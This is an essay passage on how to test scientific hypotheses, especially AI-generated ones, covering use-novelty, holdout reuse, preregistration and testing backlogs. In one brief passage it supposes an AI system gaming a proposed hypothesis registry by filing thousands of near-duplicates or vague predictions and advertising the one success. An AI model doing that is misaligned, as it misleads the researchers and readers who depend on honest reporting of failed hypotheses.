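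The philosopher John Worrall has defended a position between these two. He argues that what matters is whether the theory's maker used the fact to build the theory, not when people discovered it. Mercury's orbit, for example, slowly turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain from the known planets. Astronomers had known of a discrepancy since 1859, and some explained it by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan, with a mass and orbit chosen to produce the right effect. In 1915 Einstein calculated the 43 arcseconds from general relativity, which had no constant he could adjust to match that figure. By Worrall's standard, the discrepancy strongly supports Einstein's theory but gives no support to the Vulcan hypothesis.

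Mill's side can still ask why a theory's history should matter if the theory and the fact are the same either way. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave a good answer in 2004. Only someone who has seen the data can fit a theory too closely to their accidental features, so a successful prediction is evidence that the theory's maker avoided this mistake. The prediction adds less evidence if people can see from the theory itself that it has nothing to adjust. That is rarely possible with a neural network, which may have millions of adjustable numbers.

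Facts that a theory was built to fit can still test it when taken together. A theory with one adjustable constant can be made to match any one measurement, but the same value of the constant must then fit the others. Perrin needed one of his thirteen methods to fix Avogadro's number, and the other twelve could have given different values.

Historians can read Einstein's papers to find out which facts he used, but it is hard to tell which ones an AI system used if it was trained on much of the published literature. The safest assumption is that any published fact may have shaped its theory. Agreement with published facts is therefore weak evidence for the theory, though a published fact that contradicts it can still refute it.

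Results that nobody has published make better tests. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a test from 2024, when the microbiologist José Penadés asked the company's Co-Scientist system how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. His team had spent most of a decade on the answer and had not published it. Co-Scientist returned five explanations and ranked the team's own first, that genetic material picks up tails from viruses and uses them to enter new species. This was impressive, but part of the answer was already public, because the team had published a paper in 2023 about how this material takes tails from viruses.

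In another of the company's examples, the results could not have leaked because the tests had not yet been done. Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs worked and two of Co-Scientist's did. But five drugs are very few, and three chosen from them at random would include both of the drugs that worked with a probability of 3/10.

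### How held-back data wear out

A held-back measurement can lose its value through use, even if nobody publishes it. Each time a theory's maker revises the theory in response to its score, some information about the held-back data gets into the theory.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how bad this can get in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using pure noise. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label of +1 or −1 chosen at random. The numbers can't predict the label, so no method can have a true accuracy above 50%. They used 10,000 records for training and held back the rest.

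They then followed a common procedure. They kept a column of numbers only if it was correlated with the label, in the same direction, in both the training and the held-back records, by at least one standard deviation in each. By luck, a column does this in the positive direction about 15.9% of the time in each half of the data, and in the negative direction equally often. About

10,000 × (0.159² + 0.159²) ≈ 500

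columns should therefore pass. When 500 columns voted on the label, they were right for over 63% of the held-back records. Their accuracy on new data was about 50%.

The 63% comes from adding up tiny coincidences. Among the held-back records, a column that passed favours the correct label by about 0.0153 on average, and its values have a spread of 1. Over 500 columns, the advantage grows to 500 × 0.0153 ≈ 7.6, while the spread grows only to √500 ≈ 22.4. A sum with that average and spread favours the correct label about 63% of the time.

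Dwork and colleagues' remedy, the reusable holdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-back data:

1. The analyst submits a question, such as how accurate a certain model is.
2. The program works out the answer on the training data and on the held-back data.
3. If the two answers are close, it returns only the training answer, which reveals almost nothing new.
4. If they are far apart, it returns the held-back answer with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
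5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the cutoff for "close" so the analyst can't work out the held-back answer by testing the boundary. In the experiment, the program kept the reported accuracy within about 4 percentage points of the true accuracy. When the researchers made 20 of the columns slightly informative, the analyst could still find a good model.

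In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-back records, as long as few of the questions use any of the budget. But the mathematical guarantee requires about 70 million held-back records for 1,000 questions, a budget of ten, and 95% confidence that every answer is within 5 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those settings for direct use, and looser ones worked with 10,000 records. Even 10,000 is far more crystals or clinical trials than most researchers could hold back.

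Another of their results is easier to apply to a small laboratory. Suppose a false theory would pass a certain test by luck once in a million times, and its maker has already received ten yes-or-no answers based on the same held-back data. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and each could have led to a different theory. The chance of a lucky pass is therefore at most

1,024 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.1%.

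After 20 answers the limit exceeds 100%, so the rule no longer guarantees anything. A laboratory with few held-back measurements should count the answers it gives out and save some measurements for a single final test.

None of this protects against errors shared by the training data and the held-back data, such as those from a thermometer that always reads 2 °C too high.

### Choosing a test

The best measurement to hold back is one on which the rival theories disagree. To compare possible measurements, people can divide the gap between the predictions by the typical error of the measurement. Suppose two theories about a new compound predict that it boils at 81.2 °C and 81.4 °C, and the measurement has an error of 0.5 °C. The gap is 0.4 errors. If they also predict that 3 g and 30 g will dissolve in a litre of water, and that measurement has an error of 3 g, the gap is 9 errors. Matching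 one solubility test would take

(9 / 0.4)² ≈ 500

measurements of the boiling point, and only if their errors were independent.

When there are many candidate theories, the best test is one where their predictions differ widely. If 97% of them predict the same reading, the test will probably eliminate only the other 3%.

Some AI-generated hypotheses cannot be compared like this because they don't predict a reading. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, finds that some hypotheses sound scientific but imply no experiment. It also finds that researchers have paid little attention to whether AI agents can design an experiment that could prove a hypothesis wrong. A hypothesis that fits every possible result has p = 1 for every test, so people should ask for a numerical prediction with an error range before they start testing.

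### Registering predictions in advance

A prediction is more convincing if others can confirm that it came before the result. Regulators and journals expect researchers to register clinical trials in advance, but the practice is less common elsewhere, partly because it means extra work.

Bisht and colleagues propose a central, public registry for hypotheses generated by AI. An AI system would have to file each hypothesis in machine-readable form before it started any simulation or automated laboratory test. Filing would take little effort because the software could do it automatically, so leaving a hypothesis out would usually be deliberate. They admit that getting everyone to agree to such a registry and comply with it would be difficult.

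The registry would be most useful for showing how many hypotheses failed. Suppose a company announces a hypothesis that passed a test with p = 0.01. The result is impressive if the registry shows that the company tested only that one, but if it tested 200, about two should have passed by luck.

A system could still file thousands of slightly different hypotheses and advertise the one that succeeded, so readers would have to count the near-duplicates it filed. It could also file predictions too vague for any measurement to contradict.

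Bisht and colleagues would also like developers to use the registry as training data, because journals publish few failures for AI systems to learn from. This seems worthwhile, but once a system has trained on an outcome, that outcome can no longer serve as a held-back test of that system. The registry could therefore delay the release of some outcomes.

People also need to make sure that AI agents drop failed hypotheses. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 AI agent runs, in which the agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%.

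### More hypotheses than tests

Six measurements can be enough for a million theories only if each measurement tests all of them at once. That is possible for a million rival laws of gravity, because one experiment with a torsion balance gives a result that every law has to match. A million proposed materials need a separate experiment each. Even if 90% fail at every stage, six rounds of testing take

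1,000,000 + 100,000 + … + 10 ≈ 1.1 million

experiments. A laboratory that ran 12,000 a week, as Molecule.one's did with small reactions, would need almost two years.

Some evidence suggests that testing is already falling behind. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that for 44%, the main obstacle to their research had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection. Of the scientists who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

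The researchers recruited scientists for the survey through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Codreanu acknowledged in an interview with Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that they did not examine whether the untested hypotheses were any good, but suspects that many are worth considering. If most are poor or nearly identical, the backlog is less of a loss, and a few cheap tests might clear much of it.

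Codreanu suggests scoring hypotheses by how feasible, novel and valuable they are, perhaps with help from AI. The order of the tests matters as well. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidates, a $10 test that eliminates 90% of the bad ones, and a $1,000 test that eliminates 99%. If nearly all the candidates are bad, running the cheap test first costs about

1,000 × $10 + 100 × $1,000 = $110,000,

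compared with just over $1 million for running the expensive test first. If the errors of the two tests are independent, about one bad candidate survives in either case. If both tests miss the same candidates, about ten survive, and the laboratory would do better to look for a different second test.
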